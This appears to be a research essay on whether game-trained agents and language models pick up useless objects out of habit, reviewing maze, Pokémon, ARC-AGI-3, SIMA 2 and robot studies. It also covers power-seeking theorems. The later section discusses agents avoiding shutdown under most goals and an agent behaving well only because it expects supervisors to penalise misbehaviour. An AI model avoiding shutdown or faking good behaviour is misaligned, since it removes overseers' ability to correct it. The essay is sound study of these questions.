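Goals in XLand can require or forbid holding an object. An agent that picks up a forbidden sphere and keeps it may lose all 900 points available in an episode. A habit of holding things conflicts with the goal of such a task about as strongly as it can, so an agent that trains on enough of these tasks should learn to leave forbidden objects alone.

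It is less clear what such an agent would do with an object that is merely useless. It might have learned to hold objects only when its goal requires it, or to hold them unless its goal forbids it. These rules differ only when holding is neither required nor forbidden, and in that case a needless pickup may waste a few timesteps or none. Adding tasks that forbid holding would therefore not by itself favor either rule, and which one the agent learns could depend on the random seed or on which is easier for the network to learn.

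Based on these results, varied training should remove acquisitive habits more reliably when they greatly reduce the agent's reward than when they barely reduce it. AdA's training should have removed such habits more effectively than the original XLand training, because careless handling could destroy objects that the agent needed. The original XLand's task filter probably left few simple tasks that rewarded leaving objects alone. The thresholds of 1% and 10% come from agents with a single task in small mazes, so we cannot use them to tell whether those few tasks were enough to remove the habit.

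More variety could even broaden the habit if every task rewards going to some object. Brown and Young found that agents trained on more distinct colours and shapes later pursued more kinds of object. None of their tasks rewarded an agent for leaving everything alone.

All of this is still a prediction, because none of the agents in these experiments received a description of its task or trained on a task that forbade taking something. A direct test would train several groups of task-conditioned agents that differ only in the share of tasks that forbid holding items and the share where holding them only wastes time, then count needless pickups on held-out tasks. If the forbidding tasks alone lowered the count to that of a matched control, the agents would have learned more restraint than predicted from these results.

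## Language-model agents and the useless key

Unlike the agents that chased keys and shields, a language model receives a description of its task in the prompt. Arghal and colleagues put a language model in small mazes and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. In about one run in six, it picked up a key that opened nothing. This experiment comes closer to the useless-key test than anything measured on the XLand or Neural MMO agents, but the researchers did not train the model in these mazes, so they could not trace the behaviour to anything it had learned in a game.

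### Three kinds of maze

The model was GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. It received each maze as a grid of characters, with # for a wall, A for the agent, G for the goal, K for a key and D for a locked door. At every step it saw the current grid and a line stating whether it was carrying the key, and it replied with a move up, down, left or right. The agent picked up the key by walking onto it. A run ended after 30 steps if the agent had not reached the goal.

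In one kind of maze, a locked door blocked the way and the agent needed the key. In another, the key remained but the door was gone. The last kind had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. As a control, the researchers also ran the agent in these mazes with the key removed. They generated 100 runs, or 100 pairs of runs, for each comparison.

| | Key needed for door | Key, no door | Two paths, key on one | Two paths, no key |
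|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Picked up the key | 100% | 17.0% | 67.3% | – |
| Moves on a shortest route | 98.7% | 97.2% | 76.0% | 74.3% |

The maze with a door tests skill, and the agent passed every time. It could also see the whole maze, so taking a useless key was not a precaution. Arghal and colleagues had first tried partly hidden mazes, but GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger OpenAI model at the time, both kept retracing their steps and walking towards known dead ends. In those mazes it would have been hard to tell whether an agent was making a detour for a key or was lost.

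With no door, the agent reached the key in 17% of runs. For 100 independent runs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. The share of correct moves averaged 97.2% but varied a lot between runs, which suggests the agent usually went almost straight to the goal and occasionally made a clear detour.

The researchers also found that 75% of the agent's non-optimal moves in these mazes went towards the key. Without a baseline, this figure is weak evidence that the key attracted the agent. If the goal is to the agent's left and the key is to its right in the same row, only one of the three wrong moves leads towards the key. If the goal is down and to the left and the key is up and to the right, both wrong moves do. An agent making random mistakes could therefore score 33% or 100%, depending on the layout. There were also few wrong moves. If a typical run took ten steps, 100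 runs would contain roughly 28 of them, and a single three-step detour would account for three.

### Was the choice of path really even?

An agent with no preference for the key should take each of two equally short paths about half the time. The tested agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. If the runs were independent, an agent with no preference would pick it up that often in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments.

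However, even without a key, the agent might favour one side, such as the right, when both paths are equally good. In separate tests, Arghal and colleagues found that reflecting or rotating a maze made no significant difference to the agent's performance, but this doesn't rule out a favourite side, because both paths count as correct. Those tests used ten runs per maze. If the key test did the same, it covered only about ten mazes, and the result could depend on which side the key was on in a few of them.

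Counting how often the agent crossed the square where the key would have been in the control runs could settle this. If it crossed that square in 50 of 100 runs, the key accounts for about 17 percentage points, and if it did so in 65, the key accounts for about two. The published control results include the agent's success and accuracy but not its path.

Another complication is that more than a quarter of the runs with a key never reached the goal. An agent that wandered down both paths could have picked up the key without preferring the path it was on, while one that got stuck near the start would have chosen neither. It would help to report the choice of path separately for runs that reached the goal.

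The researchers also compared the squares the agent visited with and without the key. On average, the two runs in a pair shared 65.6% of their squares, which the researchers consider low. But two runs without a key would also differ whenever the agent happened to take different paths, so judging whether 65.6% is low requires the overlap between pairs of keyless runs as a baseline.

The results also do not show that the key made the agent less successful. The gap between 71.4% and 75.5% is about four percentage points, and its margin of error is around 12 points if we treat the two sets of runs as independent.

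Even if the preference for the key's path is real, that path took no extra steps, so choosing it was consistent with the instruction to use as few steps as possible. The 17% figure is smaller, but it is better evidence of an acquisitive habit if the key lay off the shortest route, because fetching it would then have gone against the instruction.

### What the prompt told the model about keys

Arghal and colleagues' prompt describes a key as something that can unlock doors and, under the label "Important", instructs the model to pick up the key before trying to open the door. It also contains an example maze with a key and a door. None of this matters when the maze has no door. The researchers ran the model at its low reasoning setting, because at higher effort it did not finish reasoning about the larger and denser mazes. With little reasoning, the model may have followed a prominent instruction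 without checking whether it applied.

The control also replaces the key with an empty square rather than a neutral object like the stone in the invented maze test, so the agent may have been drawn to any unusual letter in a grid made mostly of walls and blanks. A fair comparison would use a stone in the control, and the prompt would also need to explain it at about the same length as the key.

The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrode the task in the prompt. Changing the prompt's wording would test this. If the prompt gave the key a made-up name but kept the rules about doors, and the agent still fetched it, the rules would be enough to explain the behaviour without any association with the word "key". The conjecture would be much more plausible if the agent still went for the key when the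 prompt kept the word but dropped the rules.

Another test would use the model's internal activity. In ordinary mazes, the researchers trained small networks to reconstruct the maze from that activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one, so many mistakes may have come from an inaccurate internal representation of the maze. The reconstructions did not include keys. Repeating the analysis in the key mazes could show whether the reconstructed goal moves towards the key before a detour. If it does, the model may be confusing the key with the goal.

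None of these tests would show whether playing games had produced the behaviour. The model could have learned to associate keys with progress from written descriptions of games, without being rewarded for collecting anything. Since GPT-OSS-20B's weights are public, a researcher could train one copy on games where every key is useful and another on the same games with many useless keys, then test both in the maze without a door. A difference in their behaviour would be evidence that experience in games had carried over.

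### Looking for an item from another game

In the Pokémon remakes *FireRed* and *LeafGreen*, the player has to bring a thirsty guard an item called TEA, which does not exist in the original game. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on its models of that name, describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro, while playing the original, concluded at several points that it needed the TEA and spent "many, many hours" trying to find it or give it to the guard.

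Here knowledge of one game clearly interfered with play in another and led the model to search for a useless object. But the search rested on a mistaken assumption that the object was necessary. Given that assumption, searching for it was sensible, unlike fetching a key in a maze that visibly has no door. A model could make this mistake without any general tendency to collect things.

In a second run, the model was told to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about events and item locations, partly to give a cleaner test of its reasoning. Comparing how long it spent looking for nonexistent items in each run would show how well such an instruction works, although two runs are a very small sample.

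Trouble reading the screen probably doesn't explain Gemini's search for the TEA. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a test suite built on similar games, notes that Gemini's harness, the software connecting it to the game, read information such as which tiles were passable directly from the game's memory. *GameBoyWorlds* attributes much of the success of models in Pokémon to such aids, but its conclusion that even frontier models cannot play these games without them is too strong. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished *FireRed* with a harness that supplied only images. That run doesn't show whether the newer model would have avoided Gemini's mistake in the original game, because *FireRed* does contain the TEA.

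An agent's assumptions can also affect its movement when no object is involved. In *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of video games for language models, OpenAI's o3-mini scored zero on *Pokémon Red*. It kept walking down, apparently because it assumed the exit was there. In a key test, an agent that always walks down will collect any key below it, which could be misread as a habit of seeking keys.

### Mistaking new games for old ones

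ARC-AGI-3 gives agents games with no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026), by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, examined 160 attempts by the two models. Both repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones, including *Tetris*, *Frogger* and *Breakout*, and wasted actions testing rules that did not apply.

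In one of these mistakes, GPT-5.5 interpreted a game about combinations of keys as *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks. An assumption from an old game can therefore make an agent overlook keys as well as chase them.

Assumptions also carried over between levels of the same game. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 solved the first level of one game in 37 actions while relying on the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. The next level required it to match shapes and push them, but the model settled on clicking each target to fill it and never recovered. Success had reinforced the wrong lesson, much as reaching a chest could reinforce chasing keys. However, the model's weights did not change between levels, and the false assumption was instead in its record of the game.

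ARC Prize used AI coding tools to compare the models' written reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person then checked the findings. The analysis describes common patterns but does not give the share of attempts in which each occurred. GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a special mode designed to make the model describe its interpretation more explicitly, which may have prompted extra comparisons with known games.

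Some of the confusion probably came from the test setup. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the history grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to interpret the game again at each step, with only brief notes to help. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI did not report how often the model mistook one game for another under each setup. That count would help separate a persistent assumption from poor memory, because a model that has lost its reasons for rejecting *Breakout* could easily propose it again.

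Newer models do far better. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with that second kind of harness (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The failures from May should therefore not be read as limits on current models.

GPT-6 Astra's behaviour changed along with its score. It wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person tested, which leaves limited room for pointless detours. It could still have made some, because people also waste actions while exploring a new game, and the action count doesn't separate needless pickups from other moves. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, so an agent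 could finish them efficiently and still gather too much in an open-ended game, where spare supplies often turn out to be useful.

### An agent trained on games full of gathering

DeepMind's SIMA 2 is a better place to look for habits learned through play. To build it, DeepMind trained a Gemini model on recordings of people playing commercial games, then used reinforcement learning on tasks in its training games. Several of those games, such as *Valheim* and *Satisfactory*, involve a lot of gathering and building. The reinforcement learning excluded *ASKA*, a Viking survival game, and the Minecraft tasks used for testing.

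*SIMA 2* mostly describes the agent following instructions in the new games. Asked to find a campfire in *ASKA*, the agent spotted one in the distance, walked over and reported that it had found it. In Minecraft it harvested coal and logs when told to. These examples show that it could apply familiar ideas in games that looked different, but testing whether it gathers out of habit requires cases in which nobody asked it to gather anything.

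DeepMind also trained SIMA 2 to avoid unnecessary activity. Some of the training data contained steps with no action, to teach the agent to stay still after finishing a task. When it later practised on its own in *ASKA*, another Gemini model scored its attempts partly on whether it avoided unnecessary actions. If SIMA 2 rarely collected useless objects, this training could be the reason, so the result would not show that playing many different games was enough to prevent this.

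Some of DeepMind's tests limit how many actions the agent may take after completing its task. An agent could fail such a test by chopping trees after reaching the campfire, but it would pass if it picked up every loose stone on the way, arrived in time and then stopped. To detect collecting on the way, a researcher could place wood and stones along the route, ask the agent only to reach the campfire, and count what it picked up.

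A copy of SIMA 2 trained on the same games, but without the gathering tasks and recordings, would be a much better baseline for this count than the original Gemini model. Without training on gameplay, the Flash-Lite version that SIMA 2 builds on completed only 3.2% of tasks in the training games, so it might leave the stones alone because it couldn't work the controls.

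## Explanations that fit the results

When an agent picks up a key it cannot use, at least four explanations are possible. It may be following a default that earned reward on average in training. It may have learned to collect keys to open chests, then come to pursue keys for their own sake. It may be exploring to find out what the key does. Or a familiar object may have distracted it. More than one explanation can be true of the same agent, but they predict different behavior in a new task.

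| Explanation | Fetches a spare key when it already has one | Stops after finding that keys do nothing | Heads for a picture of a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default that pays on average | If spares were usually useful in training | Only if training rewarded stopping | No |
| Means that has become an end | Yes | No | Only if it mistakes the picture for a key |
| Exploration | Rarely | Yes | Perhaps once |
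| Distraction | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |

Exploration is the easiest explanation to recognise, because it should fade as the agent learns. AdA's extra handling of objects mostly fits, since it went straight to the right pair after a demonstration. The key agents don't fit, because they kept collecting keys after picking up plenty. But every key could open a chest in their training, so they would have behaved this way whether they collected keys by default or as an end in itself.

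### When always taking pays

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how a wasteful default can survive training. Suppose a task requires a certain object with probability p. The object is worth b if the task requires it and nothing otherwise, and taking it always carries a penalty of c, for instance from lost time. The agent can work out from its task description whether it needs the object, but doing so carries a penalty of k per task.

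An agent that always takes the object earns pb − c on average, while one that takes it only when needed earns p(b − c) − k. The difference between them is:

[p(b − c) − k] − [pb − c] = (1 − p)c − k

Reading the task therefore pays only if k is less than (1 − p)c, which is the cost of a needless pickup multiplied by how often the object is needless. With b = 10 and c = 1, the results are:

| Chance that the task requires the object | Always take it | Take it only when needed | Reading pays if k is below |
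|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.0 | 7.2 − k | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 − k | 0.7 |

The object's value, b, does not affect the limit, because both agents have the object whenever they need it. It does affect whether always taking the object is better than never taking it, since always taking it is better only if pb is greater than c.

A network doesn't pay a fee each time it reads its task, so k has to stand for things like extra training and mistakes. Mistakes alone can make reading a bad bargain. Suppose the agent misreads a share e of its tasks, whether or not they require the object, and reading has no other cost. It loses b − c whenever it leaves behind an object it needed, and c whenever it takes one it didn't. Reading then pays only if:

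e < (1 − p)c / [p(b − c) + (1 − p)c]

With p = 0.8, the agent can misread at most 2.7% of its tasks before it would do better to take everything. With p = 0.3, it can misread about 21%. The limit now depends heavily on the object's value. If b is 100 instead of 10 and p is 0.8, the limit falls to about 0.25%, because missing one object loses as much as 99 needless pickups.

According to this model, an agent's behaviour in a new task depends on how often the object was useful in training and how much effort it took to collect. Two agents in the same maze with the same useless key could behave differently if one had usually needed keys in training and the other seldom had. The shield experiment comes close to testing this, and the agents whose training nearly always included monsters did collect more shields.

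Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem about rare levels uses similar reasoning, with (1 − p)c as the average loss from the habit. Neither the theorem nor this model describes how a network learns. Training makes many small adjustments and never compares two finished rules, so a small but steady loss might eventually remove a default.

### When a means becomes an end

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a stand-in goal when it correlates with reward in training and is easier to learn than the real one. It may be easier because it depends on simpler features, or because the agent achieves it more often and so gets more frequent feedback. They suggest that more frequent feedback made collecting keys easier to learn, since an agent always has to pick up a key before it can earn reward from a chest.

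Such a goal does little harm while it agrees with the real one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which even slight confusion between the two leads to the worst possible result. An agent moves between three states. It earns nothing in the common state, and if it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step but can move on to a goal state that earns it M points. After reaching the goal state, it returns to the common state.

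If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the agent spends about 100 steps in the common state each time round. In this example, the designers' reward function mistakenly gives 5 points for being in the intermediate state, because that state leads to the goal.

| Behaviour | True reward per step | Mistaken reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Keep going round to the goal | 0.97 | 1.03 |
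| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the mistaken reward stops at the intermediate state and never reaches the goal, which is worse than doing nothing. With these values of M and ε, any mistaken reward above about 0.99 has the same effect, even though that is only 1% of the goal's value.

Marklund and colleagues identify two features of the environment that make this possible. The agent can reach the rewarding state only rarely, and it can stay in or return to the intermediate state without limit, although the true reward there is well below average. Their theorem covers only this three-state example, but they expect the same problem in more complex environments. They describe an agent trained on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward function learned from people's judgements. The agent had to use a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top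 rung indefinitely. The learned function rewarded it for being there, while finishing the level would have ended the game.

In these cases, the reward function is wrong. Many systems learn their reward function from people's choices, and a person may choose a situation because of what it will lead to. A standard learning method can then wrongly assign reward to the situation itself. This result does not apply directly to the key agents, whose reward function was correct and rewarded only opening chests. If they valued keys for their own sake, the error arose in the network.

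The two conditions still help explain why the key agents' habit was usually mild. An agent can pick up each key only once, so it eventually runs out of keys and goes back to the chests. The pictures of keys in the corner of the screen never ran out, and agents that chased them kept chasing them for the rest of the episode. By the same reasoning, an agent that valued gathering for its own sake could do much worse in a world where trees and ore grow back.

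A new rule could help show whether an agent collects keys as an end in itself or only by default. Suppose each key after the first destroys a chest, and an agent with a memory, such as AdA, has several trials to discover this. It should learn to stop after one key if it still wants chests, but carry on if it wants keys. The agent would need training on other rules of this kind, because otherwise its failure to stop might only show that it had not understood the rule.

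### What the power-seeking theorems cover

Most formal results about power-seeking concern agents quite unlike the ones in these experiments, so the results are limited as a more general explanation. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* deals with agents that play perfectly. It measures the power of a position by the best return an agent could achieve from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. For example, if each final state has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent that can reach only one expects 1/2, while an agent that can choose between two expects 2/3 because it can pick the better one.

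"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that, under certain symmetry conditions, actions that keep more options open are optimal for most reward functions. Here "most" means that if the rewards in any reward function are reassigned among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions favour the action with more options as favour the alternative. In *Pac-Man*, for instance, dying leaves the player in a single final state, so an optimal player would avoid it under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

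These theorems apply to finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. The paper only conjectures that optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources when they value the future almost as much as the present. It even includes an environment where seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. In a maze without locks, a key opens nothing, so an optimal agent that wants to leave quickly would walk past it. The theory can therefore help explain why agents learn to gather useful things, but not why they keep gathering things that don't help them.

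*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to agents that do not play perfectly. The new result requires only that an agent's decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that changes to its settings, such as which outcomes it favours, can redirect its choices. This covers many more kinds of agent, but the conclusion still concerns what happens across a range of possible settings, so it does not predict what a particular trained network will do with a key.

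Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address the question more directly in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent has learned a goal drawn at random from all those for which its behaviour in training would have been optimal. The agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down or continue.

Suppose that if the agent continues, it can reach any of n states repeatedly. Shutdown is the best choice only if the agent's goal assigns it a higher reward than any of these states, because the agent can collect the shutdown reward only once. Swapping the shutdown reward with that of any one of the n states produces a goal that favours continuing. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has at least n counterparts that favour continuing, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 80% when n is 4.

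Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume a randomly chosen goal, a finite world, no negative rewards, an agent that gives enough weight to the future, and a new situation from which the agent cannot reach any state it visited in training. The random choice of goal is the least realistic assumption for game agents. Because training places no limits on how a goal might reward the new states, the theorem gives equal weight to every way of rearranging those rewards. In the experiments, mice that had always found cheese in the corner still went there after the cheese moved, whereas most of those arrangements would have sent them to some arbitrary square.

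Power-seeking could still arise without randomly chosen goals if gaining options often coincided with reward in training, as in the argument Amodei describes.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* proposes another way that training could strengthen power-seeking. An agent with the wrong goals might behave well because it expects its supervisors to penalise misbehaviour, and the reward it earns would then reinforce those goals. This requires an agent that can predict how its supervisors will react, so it is an implausible explanation for the key agents, which chose each move from the current picture of a maze.

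Philosophers have also questioned how much the theorems establish. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines them as evidence about existential risk and, according to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that they do not strongly support worries about catastrophe. The second paper also proves that we cannot rank every set of options by how much power it gives an agent unless we know something about the agent's goals. For example, whether a key or a shield gives an agent more power may depend on what the agent wants to do.

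### Distraction by familiar objects

The clearest evidence that a familiar object can distract an agent comes from robotics. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. The models learned by imitating demonstrations, so the results may not apply fully to agents trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers put them in simulated scenes from their training but gave them new instructions, such as picking up an object that had previously been in the background.

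Averaged over three models, the robot touched the correct object in 39.0% of trials. When the researchers removed the object from the original task and kept the same instructions, this rose to 64.4%, and the task completion rate rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. The familiar object apparently distracted the robot from the one it was supposed to pick up. But the improvement could also come from the scene being less cluttered, so a stricter control would remove an unrelated object instead.

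An agent that seems attracted to an object may instead be moving towards the place where the object used to be. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded the internal activity of a robot model called π0.5 during one task and inserted it while the model was working on another. The robot followed the path from the first task in 99.6% of episodes, although the scene was different. A useless-key test should therefore vary the key's position, because otherwise an agent that has learned a route might appear to be seeking keys.

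It is also hard to predict which features will attract an agent. In mazes, Brown and Young found that agents usually responded more to an object's shape than to its colour, with crosses the most influential feature and black the least. Langosco and colleagues found that colour mattered more to a maze agent that had learned to reach a yellow line, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A stone that shares the key's most influential feature would therefore be a poor control, because an agent might take it for the same reason it takes the key.

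### Whether knowing the task is enough

There is a good argument that none of this should matter much for an agent that knows its task. Needless pickups waste time, so the agent has an incentive to switch its behaviour when the task changes, and its input contains the information it needs to do so. XLand's agents had to use that information to score well, because the same world could come with very different goals.

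But an agent learns to switch only where switching helped during training, and the robot models show how specific this learning can be. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, had learned to rely on instructions for some tasks but could do without them for others. Fang and colleagues ran it on its original tasks without instructions. In one set, where the scene indicated what to do, its success rate barely changed, from 98.4% to 98.2%. In another, where the scene stayed the same and only the instruction distinguished the tasks, the rate fell from 97.9% to 10.0%.

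This became a problem when an instruction conflicted with a familiar scene. In tests where the instruction named a different object from the one in the original task, OpenVLA-OFT touched the named object in 2.0% of trials and the original one in 99.6%.

A robot can gain little from reading its instructions, so training gives it only a weak incentive to learn to read them well. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that received them.

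The models do take in the instruction. Grant and colleagues found that all five of the language-guided models they studied encoded it internally, but four gave it less weight than the scene when the scene alone was enough to identify the task. Fang and colleagues were able to increase its influence without retraining the original model. They calculated the robot's action twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerated the difference:

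a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

Here a₀ is the action without the instruction, a₁ is the action with it, and ω above 1 gives the instruction more influence. When a separately trained vision-only model supplied a₀, this raised the rate at which π0.5 touched the correct object from 30.8% to 46.3%. Some of the failures therefore came from π0.5 underusing information it already had.

XLand's agents had a much stronger incentive to read their goals than these robots had to read their instructions. However, the goal was useful mainly for finding out what to pursue, and the agents gained little or nothing by using it to leave a harmless object alone.
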